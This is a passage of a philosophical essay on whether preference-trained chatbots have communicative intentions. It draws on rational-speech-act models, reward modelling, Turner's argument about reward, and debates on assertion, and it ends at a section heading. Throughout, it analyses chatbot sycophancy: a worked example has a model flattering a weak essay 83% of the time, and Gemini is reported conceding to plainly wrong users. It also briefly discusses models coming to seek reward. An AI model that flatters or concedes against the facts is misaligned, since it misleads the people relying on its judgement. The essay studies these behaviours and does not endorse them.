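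The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones while varying grid size, obstacle density and the arrangement of goals. The agent did worse on harder grids, but it did about as well when they transformed a grid without making it harder. This is roughly how one would expect an agent of limited ability to behave if it were trying to reach the goal.

They then used probes, simple classifiers that test whether information can be read from a model's internal states. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and plans covering several moves. The agent's actions broadly fitted this map. After the model reasoned about its move, the spatial information became less prominent and information about the next action became more prominent.

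The map changes how one should interpret the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent turns left when the goal is on the right. If its internal map wrongly places the goal on the left, the turn is evidence that it is pursuing the goal, even though the behaviour alone would suggest otherwise. Because the researchers can see the agent's action and estimate its belief, they are better placed to infer its desire. They conclude that behavioural tests are not enough to work out what an agent is pursuing.

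An interpretationist could accept all this as extra evidence without requiring it. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that keeps playing a certain kind of attack although nothing inside it represents that attack. Each instance results from a new search through the possible moves. Failing to find a "please the writer" state in a chatbot would not show that the pattern was unreal, but it would leave the claim that the chatbot has a functional intention without direct support.

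For the chatbot, the map would correspond to an estimate of whether the writer believes her essay is strong, and the moves to the choice between flattery and candour. The comparison is harder than on a grid, where the goal has a definite location and anyone can compute the shortest route. Even a good match would not show that the chatbot uses the estimate to choose, because a network may carry information that it doesn't use. To test this, researchers would have to change the estimate inside the model without changing the writer's words, and see whether the flattery changed.

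## The view that preference training builds in a model of the listener

Cognitive scientists have a formula for how people choose words with a listener in mind, and the formula for the best preference-trained model closely resembles it. On one interpretation, preference training gives a chatbot something that works like an imagined listener. This would provide much of what a functional intention requires, because a speaker who can anticipate a listener's response can choose words to produce it.

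### Choosing words for an imagined listener

The formula belongs to the rational speech act framework. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in layers. The bottom layer is a literal listener, who hears a sentence, rules out every state of the world in which it is false, and infers nothing more. The next is a speaker, who chooses sentences according to what they would lead that listener to believe. If s is the state the speaker wants to convey and u is a possible utterance, then

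P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L(s | u) − C(u)]).

L(s | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to s after hearing u. C(u) is a penalty for saying u, which might be larger for longer sentences. α sets how strongly the speaker favors the best utterance. ∝ means "is proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every available utterance and divide each result by the total.

Suppose a friend has read the writer's essay and can say "it's good" or "it's brilliant", which are equally easy to say. The writer thinks the essay is equally likely to be merely good or brilliant. "It's good" is true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it still gives each a probability of 50%. "It's brilliant" is true only of a brilliant essay, so a literal listener who hears it gives that case a probability of 100%. If the friend thinks the essay is brilliant and α is 1, the two utterances score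 0.5 and 1, so the friend says "it's brilliant" two thirds of the time. If α is 2, the scores are 0.25 and 1, and the friend says "it's brilliant" 80% of the time. If the friend thinks the essay is merely good, "it's brilliant" scores zero, so the friend always says "it's good".

A shrewder listener can reason backwards from this. With α at 1, a friend would say "it's good" every time if the essay were merely good, but only a third of the time if it were brilliant. On hearing "it's good", the writer should therefore assign a 75% probability to her essay being merely good. This is Grice's idea that people convey more than they literally say because listeners ask why they didn't say something else.

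The speaker in the basic formula does not meet the recognition condition. The friend imagines a listener who takes words literally and doesn't think about anyone's purposes. Only a speaker who anticipates the shrewder listener can make use of the listener recognising an intention. So even a chatbot that matched the basic formula perfectly would support only the weak claim.

### The bounded pragmatic speaker

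Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, treats communication as a game in which a speaker has an intention to get across and the listener has to infer it. A speaker with unlimited computing power and a perfect copy of the listener could try out every possible utterance. Real speakers can't, so Nguyen gives them a base speaker, which suggests sensible things to say, and an imagined listener, which estimates how likely each one is to convey the intention. Writing z\* for the intention, a bounded pragmatic speaker chooses utterances by

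P(u) ∝ base(u) × listener(z\* | u).

Scontras and colleagues describe a close relative of this formula for people, in which some utterances simply come to mind more easily than others.

The optimum for preference training was p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Nguyen matches it to the bounded pragmatic speaker like this:

| Bounded pragmatic speaker | Preference training | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Answer | y |
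| Base speaker | The starting model | p₀(y) |
| Imagined listener | The reward, divided by β and exponentiated | exp(r(y)/β) |
| Rescaling so that probabilities add up to one | The same | Z |
| Method of inference | Training to reduce the divergence from p\* | KL(p ‖ p\*) |

The last row describes variational inference, in which statisticians approximate a distribution that is too hard to compute by finding the closest match among more convenient distributions. Preference training approximates p\* in this way, so if p\* is a bounded pragmatic speaker, training is variational inference on a bounded pragmatic speaker. In the weak-essay example, the factor of 7.39 that raises the probability of flattery from 40% to 83% represents the imagined listener.

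Nguyen finds the match surprising because, as far as anyone knows, nobody designed RLHF with models of human cognition in mind. *CRAFT* (2026) extends the formula to several speakers who each know only part of the situation. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites Nguyen in suggesting that fine-tuning may indirectly make a model's answers better suited to conversation.

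### Almost anything can play the listener

The algebra is correct, but the definition of a bounded pragmatic speaker is too easy to satisfy. Nguyen also shows that *any* language model satisfies it if the same model plays both base speaker and listener. Multiplying the model's probabilities by themselves changes the distribution (a 60–40 split becomes 69–31) but leaves the most probable utterance the same. Nguyen accepts that this case looks trivial and uses it mainly to suggest which parts of a model to improve. But it means that a base model already has a "listener" in this sense before preference training.

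The same goes for rewards. A program might give an answer one point if it avoids the letter e and zero otherwise. We can multiply exp(r/β) by a constant small enough to keep it below 1, treat the result as the probability that a listener infers the intended meaning, and assign the remaining probability to some other meaning. The constant cancels when we normalize, so a model trained on this reward is a bounded pragmatic speaker too. If the reward model deserves to be called a listener, it must be because of what it has learned from the raters.

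The reward model has learned to predict approval. In the human account, the listener infers a state of the world from words, so we can work out what the writer would conclude about each possibility from hearing "it's good". A reward model returns only a single number. If it gives a summary 6 out of 10, we can't tell whether a reader would find the summary unfaithful or just too long. Nguyen makes much the same point by picturing the real listener as a grid, with a row for every intention and a column for every utterance, and the reward model as only one row of it. The reward model also predicts only a person's immediate judgement, not what the person will go on to do.

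I think the comparison is still partly right. People usually have to understand an answer before judging it, so a reward model that predicts their choices well may have to learn a lot about how readers interpret answers. That would make it a partial model of a reader, though that reader is a rater, not the writer who asked about her essay.

Nguyen takes the match to suggest that people and preference-trained models think in similar ways. But Scontras and colleagues intend their formulas to describe the problem that speakers face, and deliberately leave open what mental process solves it. The formulas therefore can't show that a chatbot runs through imagined listeners before responding, because they don't show that people do this before speaking.

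### After the reward model is gone

Developers can keep a reward model running alongside a chatbot. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In this setup, something like an imagined listener helps choose each answer. After ordinary preference training, however, the network writes answers without the reward model.

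Nguyen compares this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow and fast thinking. The starting model and the reward model together form a slow system, and training caches its conclusions in a fast one, the finished chatbot. But a cache can hold results without the procedure that produced them. Someone who has only memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 can't work out 17 × 18. A chatbot might likewise have learned which answers raters like without keeping anything that predicts a listener's response. Alternatively, training might have rebuilt such a predictor inside the network. Which of these happened is a question about the network's internal states.

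The reward does survive in one sense, since anyone who has both the finished model and its starting point can recover it. In the essay example, the gap between flattery and candour is

0.5 × [log(0.83/0.40) − log(0.17/0.60)] ≈ 1,

which is the gap we started with. But this calculation needs the starting model's probabilities, and the finished chatbot doesn't look those up when it answers the writer.

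To test this implicit reward, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and separate reward models from the same six language models, using the same comparisons. The implicit ones were less reliable when answers were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. They were less reliable apparently because they depend more on the particular words. Raising the implicit reward for one answer can leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward for another answer with the same meaning. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit rewards consistently did worse than separate ones.

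This result is some evidence against the view that preference training builds in a model of the listener, because a modeled listener who understands meanings should react similarly to two wordings of the same praise. But the language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they learned directly from comparisons, so the result may not carry over to large chatbots trained against a separate reward model.

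In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a route through a network of points visits each point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones more than 99% of the time on new examples, yet the model could not write a single correct route. So even if we could infer a listener's preferences from a chatbot's probabilities, those preferences might have little influence on what the chatbot writes.

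### Whether a rating measures belief or action

Grice's speaker aims at a belief, and so does the speaker in the basic formula. But people also talk in order to get others to do things. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compared three simulated speakers:

- **The belief speaker** maximises log L(w | u), where w is the true state of the world.
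- **The action speaker** picks the best action for the listener and maximises the log of the probability that the listener takes it.
- **The combined speaker** maximises the listener's average reward, weighting each action by how likely the listener is to take it.

In the simplest language game, where the speaker has to pick out one correct object, all three behave identically. To tell them apart, Sumers and colleagues gave each colour and shape a value, and an object was worth the sum of the two. The speaker could send one message about the value of one colour or shape, and the listener, who believed it, chose among three objects. If circles are worth 1, saying they are worth 2 is false, but it may get the listener to choose the best object.

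Across all 84 possible sets of three objects, the results were:

| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Average reward now | Average reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The two speakers concerned with action helped the listener more with the immediate choice, but left the listener with false beliefs that were less useful for other choices. When these speakers had to consider all nine objects at once, they told the truth more often (44% and 53% of the time), and their messages became much more useful for other choices.

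A rating records an action, the rater's choice of one answer over another. A chatbot trained on ratings is therefore most like the action speaker, except that the relevant action is the rater's choice rather than what the writer does about her essay. When raters can check an answer and prefer to be told the truth, aiming at their beliefs and aiming at their approval lead to the same words, as in the simplest game. In cases of flattery, the two aims lead to different words. Ratings also record only the immediate choice, so they leave out the wider range of consequences that made the simulated speakers more truthful. They would reflect more of these consequences if graders waited to see whether a literary agent accepted the essay.

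A chatbot with mixed aims would resemble a human speaker in this respect. In two experiments reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), people considered both the listener's beliefs and the listener's actions, and traded one off against the other when the two conflicted.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, put language models in the speaker's place, as a guide telling tourists which mushrooms taste good. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral from before and after RLHF. Both models became more truthful and more helpful, but preference training didn't push them consistently towards either aim. The fitted weight on helpfulness, on a scale from 0 (only truth matters) to 1 (only helpfulness matters), rose from 0.56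 to 0.68 for Llama 2 but fell from 0.55 to 0.50 for Mixtral.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering had a larger effect. The weight for the preference-trained Mixtral rose from 0.50 to 0.85, and most of the models told more falsehoods, far more of them helpful. Working through what the tourist would believe and do can evidently change what a model says. But this reasoning is written out, and Nguyen notes that models can learn to reason this way by imitating records of human thought, not from the reward.

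### Fitting a model of politeness

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find the weights a chatbot gives to a listener's reactions. Its stories are close to the essay example: someone has made a cake, a poem or a presentation and asks the speaker for an opinion. The prompt tells the language model what the speaker really thinks, from one to five stars, and the model chooses among eight replies, consisting of four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both kind and informative about a one-star cake tend to choose something like "not amazing".

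The researchers explained these choices with a model of polite speech that Erica Yoon and others had developed for people. It gives each reply a total utility:

U(u) = w_inf × log L₁(s | u) + w_soc × E[V(s) | u] + w_pre × log L₁(φ | u).

L₁ is the shrewder listener, who considers why the speaker chose those words. The first term, for informing, is higher the more likely she is to work out the speaker's true opinion, s. The second, for pleasing, is the number of stars she would expect from the reply. The third, for how the speaker appears, is higher the more likely she is to think that the speaker is balancing information against kindness in the proportion φ, where 1 means all information and 0 all kindness.

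The third term is closer to the recognition condition than anything in the basic formula, because it concerns what the listener thinks the speaker is trying to do. But φ is the balance the speaker wants to project, which may differ from the real one. A flatterer who wants to seem candid has a high φ, and relies on the listener misreading his intention.

For people told to be informative, the fitted φ was 0.49 and the weight on appearance was 0.62, compared with 0.37 and 0.44 for people told to be kind. Murthy and colleagues then tested Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models current in early 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. Compared with no reasoning, low effort raised φ by 0.23 and medium effort by 0.21, so the reasoning models projected more concern with information. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models much more than they shifted people. When told to make someone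 feel good, the models had a low weight on informing, a high weight on appearance and a low φ. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, along with a low weight on actually pleasing the listener.

An interpretationist might take these weights as a rough description of what the models want, but the evidence for that is fairly thin. On replies held back from the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for the same formula with randomly chosen weights. The fitted weights are therefore better than arbitrary ones, but they were not compared with any explanation that leaves out the listener. In some versions of the task, the model had to say what another person would say, which tests its knowledge of manners more than its own aims. The researchers also varied the speaker's goals, but not how the listener would understand the words. If the model were told that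 this particular baker takes "not amazing" as high praise, a speaker guided by an imagined listener should choose something else, whereas a speaker with a simple habit of politeness would still use the same words.

Murthy and colleagues tested how training changes the weights in two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on two sets of feedback with two methods (direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning), for eight runs in total, and repeated the politeness test at regular intervals. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Feedback chosen for helpfulness and harmlessness led to more weight on pleasing, while feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on informing. φ ended at about 0.7 in all four reinforcement learning runs.

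But the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. Qwen put more weight on informing and less on appearance than Llama throughout, and training on the same feedback did not make their overall profiles more alike. This suggests that preference training adjusts a way of treating listeners that a model already has. We can't tell from these results where that way of treating listeners came from, because both starting models were already instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them to behave as assistants. Finding out whether preference training can create these priorities, rather than only adjust them, would require running the same test on base models.

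## The view that rewarding text does not create intentions about minds

A reward model may predict very well what people like to read, but it only scores text. Stone and Stojnić use this fact to argue, without claiming proof, that chatbots lack communicative intentions. They still think that "it's a stunning piece" keeps its ordinary English meaning whatever produced it, and that the harder question is whether the chatbot means anything by it.

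### Scores for wording

A speaker who means that an essay is strong wants to get that proposition across, and will use whatever words do the job. A reward model scores particular texts in particular conversations. Stone and Stojnić argue that nothing guarantees that texts expressing one proposition will consistently score higher than texts expressing another. They imagine an agent that prefers certain words regardless of what the words mean in context. A user asks which of two claims is right, P or Q, and adds that she thinks it's P. Compare their agent, in the last row, with a candid speaker and an ordinary flatterer:

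| Agent | If P is right | If Q is right |
|---|---|---|
| Candid speaker | "Yes, it's P" | "No, it's Q" |
| Ordinary flatterer | "Yes, it's P" | "Yes, it's P" |
| Agent that likes the word "yes" | "Yes, it's P" | "Yes, it's Q" |

The flatterer tells her she is right in both cases. The agent that likes "yes" gives the correct answer in both cases but opens with "yes" even where it makes no sense, so it isn't using the word to get her to accept anything.

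Rewarding wording can also make a model look as if it aims to affect the reader's beliefs. Suppose raters like warm language, so that a warm comment on the weak essay gets a reward of 1 and a plain comment gets 0, whatever the comment says. The starting model gives warm praise 35% of the time, plain praise 5%, warm criticism 10% and plain criticism 50%. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the warm comments by 7.39. Praise of either kind then rises from 40% to 68%, although the reward does not depend on whether the comment praises the essay. Anyone who saw only these percentages would probably conclude that the raters had rewarded flattery.

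However, the scores depend on the beliefs of raters who usually understand what they read, so a good reward model has to capture some of the meaning too. The requirement to favour a proposition "consistently" may also be too strict, since people don't favour the same proposition in every conversation either. The useful test is whether the score stays similar within one conversation when the wording changes but the message doesn't.

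This reply shows that a reward can depend on propositions, but Grice's speaker intends to affect a mind. A rater who already knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain will prefer the answer that says so, and reading it changes none of his beliefs. His beliefs help explain the score, which doesn't measure any change in them. The reward alone therefore doesn't show that a model aims to affect listeners' beliefs. This removes one argument for the weak claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

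### Optimising without committing

You can want both to finish an essay tonight and to go to the cinema, but you can't sensibly intend to do both. Stone and Stojnić take this kind of distinction between goals and intentions from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained intentions by the limits on how much people can think through. Once you form an intention, you are committed to it and mostly consider options that fit it, so you may miss a better one. For example, a writer who has decided on a literary agent works on the covering letter and stops comparing agents, even if a more suitable one is taking clients.

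Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever choices score best. Stone and Stojnić say it is not clear that this involves commitment to any particular outcome. If it doesn't, that counts against the weak claim as well as the strong one, because intentions serve largely to keep an agent committed to an outcome while circumstances change.

But the optimisation happens during training. The finished chatbot just produces one piece of text after another, and each piece limits what can sensibly follow. An answer that opens with "What a stunning piece" has already ruled out some continuations. That isn't enough to count as commitment, since a ball rolling down a groove has also ruled out some paths. A better candidate would be a state that settled where the answer was going before the text reached that point.

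Some behavioural evidence comes from GPT-4, which, when told to get a user to say "banana", kept the aim and changed its approach as the user's replies changed. Philosophers may still disagree about whether this is enough for intention. The causal definition that Ward and colleagues proposed does not require commitment, so an agent that recalculated everything at every step could satisfy it. On Bratman's account, that agent would have goals but perhaps not intentions.

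### Other people's preferences

Stone and Stojnić object that reward models track the pooled preferences of crowd workers, while a communicative intention concerns the attitudes of the person being addressed. In response to developers who speak of shared human values, they cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of making group decisions can meet certain plausible conditions of fairness unless one person dictates the result.

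A small example shows how a pooled score can correspond to nobody's attitude. Three raters compare a candid, a flattering and an evasive comment on the essay:

- Rater 1 prefers candid to flattering, and flattering to evasive.
- Rater 2 prefers flattering to evasive, and evasive to candid.
- Rater 3 prefers evasive to candid, and candid to flattering.

Candid beats flattering, flattering beats evasive, and evasive beats candid, each by two votes to one. A reward model that gives each comment a single number can't represent this cycle. The best it can do is give all three the same score, which amounts to predicting that the raters are indifferent, although no rater was.

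Stone and Stojnić add that the ratings mix many qualities of an answer, so a "good" answer isn't simply one that the audience understands or believes. A sceptic could conclude that reward has nothing to do with changes in anyone's mind.

Still, the people who shape a habit or aim need not be the people it is later directed at. A child learns from parents and teachers how to comfort somebody. When she comforts a stranger years later, it would be odd to say that her intention concerns her parents. The same could be true of a chatbot if its training left it with a general way to infer what would please a listener from what that listener has written. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments like the pooling objection, which replace a mental explanation of a model's behaviour with a different causal story. It finds them a powerful but not conclusive challenge to attributing mental states.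 The pooling objection therefore removes one reason for believing the weak claim but doesn't refute that claim.

### No place for recognition

Grice also required the speaker to aim to affect the hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that aim. Stone and Stojnić ask what this would even mean as a constraint on a reward for text.

A reward for Gricean intentions would have to distinguish between two writers who receive the same words. One comes to believe her essay is strong because she recognises that the chatbot is trying to tell her so, as Grice's account requires. The other is in low spirits, and the friendly tone cheers her up so much that she rereads her essay more kindly and comes to the same belief. The prompt x and the answer y are the same in both cases, so the reward r(x, y) is too, and no reward that depends only on text can favour one route over the other. To include the difference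 in the reward, developers would have to ask readers why they formed their beliefs.

Praise works through recognition, so a model that gets results with praise relies on recognition whether or not recognition is part of the reward. But relying on something does not require intending it. Walking relies on friction, and hardly anyone who crosses a room intends there to be friction. The objection is a good one, but it applies only to the strong claim. A chatbot could aim to make the writer happy, or even to make her believe something, without its training having distinguished between ways of producing that effect.

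*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than this argument does. It reasons that language models can't understand minds because they can't learn causal relations. That claim is about what models can represent, so experiments provide more direct evidence about it than the form of the reward does.

### Whether newer systems make it harder

Stone and Stojnić anticipate the objection that their argument applies only to older chatbots. Developers now add hidden instructions, retrieved documents and the results of other programs to what the model reads, and many models write long reasoning before they answer. Stone and Stojnić think this makes communicative intentions harder to attribute, because the additions constrain the model's choices without making it better at recognising what the user needs to know, and the same reward model still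 selects the answer.

The last step of the argument applies to only part of current training, though checkable rewards strengthen the case for this view because they have even less to do with an audience. But written reasoning changed how models in the mushroom experiment weighed truth against helpfulness. If a model writes down what a tourist will believe and do, and its answer changes as a result, that is a more visible candidate for an intention to affect a listener than anything we see in a model that answers at once. Such a model's answers may be harder to trace back to a reward, but we don't normally trace people's intentions back to the rewards that shaped them either.

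### Implicit intentions and tokens

Stone and Stojnić present the debate as a puzzle about three claims that can't all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept it and instead deny that chatbot talk is meaningful. They argue that when Sita says a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but that nothing settles this when a language model outputs the same sentence.

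Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument threatens the weak claim because they require so little for an intention. The speaker doesn't have to be able to put it into words, or even have a concept of communication. They define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to speak, that is enough. This is very close to a functional intention, and they deny that language models have even implicit intentions.

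They start with how models take in text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments such as "ea", and gives each token a number. It chooses the tokens mainly by how often they occur, so they may not match units of meaning. "Bat" gets the same encoding in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. They say the network has no way to distinguish its input from a string of amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

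All this is true of the input, but something similar is true of people. "Bat" sounds the same in both sentences, and the signals in the auditory nerve aren't labelled as speech. Inside the network, though, the numbers that represent a word like "bat" change with the words around it. Stone and Stojnić, who share the doubts about intentions, explain how training pushes occurrences of "racket" apart, some towards "tennis" and "serve" and others towards "din" and "banging". They report strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses.

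Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because models are trained throughout to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs would be about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention would be to predict the next one. This is a poor description of preference training, which rewards whole answers and moves the model away from what was most likely in its data. The inference is doubtful even for a base model. Working out who wrote a letter of complaint and what the writer wants helps to predict how the letter continues. A model that represents the writer's aim can use that representation when continuing the letter, and the representation then shapes the words much as the writer's intention would have.

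The remaining argument is that a chatbot's answers depend partly on chance. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she will remember that the F train goes to West 4th Street and tell them to take it. She can word this in several ways, but the directions will be the same. A chatbot usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The possible continuations may contradict each other, so the chatbot can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The chatbot in the essay example flatters 83% of the time and is candid the other 17%, so there can't be one settled intention to flatter behind all its answers.

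But a random choice can come before an intention. A friend who tosses a coin to decide whether to be candid still means what she says afterwards. Temperature is also a setting outside the network. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so in principle the output stops varying, although the network is unchanged. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give 0.7 or 0.8 as the best setting for language models. It would be strange if a chatbot had no intentions at 0.7 and acquired some when an engineer lowered the temperature to zero.

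If any of these arguments worked, both the weak and the strong claim would fail. But each is an inference about what a network can represent from facts about its input, its training target or the random sampling of its output, with no evidence about the internal states between input and output.

### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that a system's aim doesn't have to match its training target in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use in preference training. Reward changes a network so that certain kinds of actions become more likely in certain kinds of situations, but it doesn't give the network a goal of getting reward. People who say that a model trained to predict tokens can intend only to predict tokens are assuming that the aim does match the target. So are people who think that chatbots must want approval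 because developers trained them on approval.

In Turner's first example, you eat pizza with friends, it tastes good, and your brain releases a reward signal. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led you there, perhaps that the pizza shop is nearby or that it would be fun to see your friends. If you weren't thinking about your brain's reward circuitry, eating the pizza won't make you start trying to activate that circuitry for its own sake.

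Or suppose that someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The presses build up routines for spotting trash and grabbing it. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should now want to press the button, because no thought about the button has ever led to a reward. (The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner later corrected this as not true in general.)

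Turner argues that developers who select for models that score well need not end up with models that want to score well. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people care about other things. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's goal happens to be the only red object around, training favours heading for red objects as much as heading for the goal.

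Applied to chatbots, this argument undercuts an inference on each side. What training strengthens depends on what was producing the rewarded answers, so we can't infer that a model cares only about text just because the reward scores text, or that it aims to please just because raters rewarded pleasing answers.

Suppose that, before preference training, 30% of the chatbot's comments on weak essays are praise from habit, 10% are praise because something in the network estimates what would please this writer, and 60% are candid. The reward is 1 for praise and 0 for candour, and β is 0.5. If training scales up both sources of praise equally, the figures become 62%, 21% and 17%. Habit still produces three times as much praise as the estimate does, because both led to the same text and the reward depends only on the text.

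Now suppose the prompts come only from writers who say that compliments make them suspicious, and raters prefer a restrained reply by the same margin. At first, habit produces praise 75% of the time and the estimate produces restraint 25% of the time. Training raises restraint to 71%. Rewarding text can therefore favour the process that takes the listener into account when that process and the habit produce different replies. It could also just teach the network another habit, such as showing restraint whenever somebody mentions suspicion. Real networks also don't separate habits from estimates so neatly. But the example shows that whether rewarding text fosters aims directed at listeners depends on the variety of the prompts and on what the starting model could already do.

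Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model makes a difference the essay had not analysed. The robot had no thoughts about the button for training to strengthen, but a base model has read about rewards and raters, so thoughts about them could be available for reinforcement. Turner has since accepted this point. Whether models actually come to seek reward is a question for experiments. The base model has also read a lot of text by people trying to persuade, comfort or flatter somebody, so whatever it learned about doing these things is also available for reinforcement.

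This makes Piwek's suggestion that later training instils implicit goals somewhat more concrete. He mentions the goals of following instructions and avoiding inappropriate responses, and adds that users' prompts and developers' hidden instructions may introduce others. None of these goals need involve affecting anyone's beliefs. But following the instruction "reassure her" does involve affecting a listener, so a model that had learned to pursue whatever its instructions specify would have a functional intention of the weak kind when given that instruction, at least while the conversation lasted.

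### Nothing to lose

Some philosophers think chatbots are the wrong kind of thing to make assertions, so better training would not help. Williams and Bayne cite the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, who argues that asserting is something an agent does intentionally, and that chatbots can't form intentions. Ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand haven't said anything, because they weren't trying to speak. Gubelmann also stresses that language models have no interests of their own.

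Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make the point about interests more precise. They argue that to assert something, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. Base models fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they can't be sanctioned.

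According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning in this sense has three conditions:

1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition and that some may meet the second, since human assessments of credibility shape them during preference training. To show why the third matters, they describe a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. People track its credibility and it responds, but it isn't asserting that the room is at 20 degrees, and nobody can punish it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, for lost credibility to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that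 current chatbots meet either requirement.

In an informal 2024 test that fits this view, Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini always conceded that the user was right, even when the user was plainly wrong. ChatGPT offered each time to recompute. Piwek thought neither chatbot responded anything like a speaker who cares about what they say and what others make of it. Both models are now old, and a few multiplications can't show much about whether a chatbot cares, but always conceding, as Gemini did, is a poor way to protect one's credibility.

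The thermometer is a convincing example of something that doesn't assert, but asserting takes more than aiming at an effect. A chess computer steers towards checkmate although losing does it no harm, and a chatbot might steer towards a pleased reply in the same way. If a chatbot did have a stable state that guided its words towards pleasing the writer, one might even describe that as caring about a property of its surroundings, and Butlin and Viebahn's third condition would look less secure. So their objection gives no independent reason to think that no such state exists. Gubelmann's objection denies intentions outright, but it counts against the weak claim only if an intention has to belong to a being with its own interests, which a functional intention, by definition, does not.

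That may seem to settle the question only by choice of words, but Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, makes the same objection to the other side. If chatbots lack intentions in the proper sense, an enthusiast can still say that they make "quasi-assertions", which pass on information just as assertions do. The sceptic has then won only a terminological victory.

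Almotahari raises a more substantial objection. He argues that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly. In a shared project, this respect demands respect in return, and anyone who withholds it is mooching. Almotahari argues that we don't owe present-day language models this respect, so they can't have it for us, and without it they can't assert anything. He rejects the reply that models could have "quasi-respect" instead, because he thinks the moral standing that comes with respect is essential to it.

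The argument infers something about chatbots' dispositions from what we owe them, so it will persuade only people who are already sure that we owe them nothing. Someone who found the disposition in a chatbot might conclude instead that we do owe it something. In any case, the argument doesn't refute the weak claim, because a speaker can lack discursive respect and still intend to affect a listener. For example, a flatterer who tells the writer that her essay is stunning intends to affect her, even though he gives no proper weight to her goal of learning what to send to an agent.

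### Whether people meet the standard

All these objections compare chatbots with people, who supposedly have the intentions Grice described. Another reply is that this standard can't be defended empirically for human language either. On this view, once we stop taking the standard for granted and compare human and language model architectures fairly, we have no good reason left to suppose that language models lack communicative intentions, and such intentions can't be what sets human minds apart.

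Research on how people produce words gives this view some support. Stone and Stojnić describe word production as a series of fast, unconscious steps. The speaker's message activates a concept, the concept activates a word and its neighbours, and the most active word is selected and given its grammatical form and sounds. Sometimes the wrong word is selected, and a person thinking of a tennis racket says "tennis bat". Sounds can also change places, so that "big feet" comes out as "fig beet". They argue it is implausible that one overriding intention controls all of this.

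They still think that people have communicative intentions and that these usually succeed. Somebody who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" has said something false because the words don't match the intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept most of this too, since their implicit intentions don't require a conscious step before each sentence. The evidence tells against the view that a speaker consciously plans every word with the hearer's recognition in mind, a view Grice had already rejected.

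If ordinary speakers often fail to meet the recognition condition, then failing to meet it isn't a defect peculiar to chatbots, and the strong claim becomes a less interesting test of whether chatbots are like us. That still doesn't show that chatbots have any aim, but human slips suggest a way to look for one. A person who said "rats" will often stop and say "I mean cats", and the correction shows what they were trying to say. Random sampling sometimes gives a chatbot an unlikely word too. If the rest of the answer returned to the message it had been heading toward, that would be some evidence of a state guiding the words. It would be evidence against such a state if the answer followed the stray word instead.

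## Views between yes and no

If an internal state of a model brought an answer back to its message after a stray word, that state would do part of what an intention does, though perhaps not all of it. Some philosophers therefore ask which properties of an intention a model's internal states have, and accept that they may have only some. Others think the intentions behind a chatbot's words belong to a speaker whom the model simulates or the user imagines.

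### Five properties of an intention

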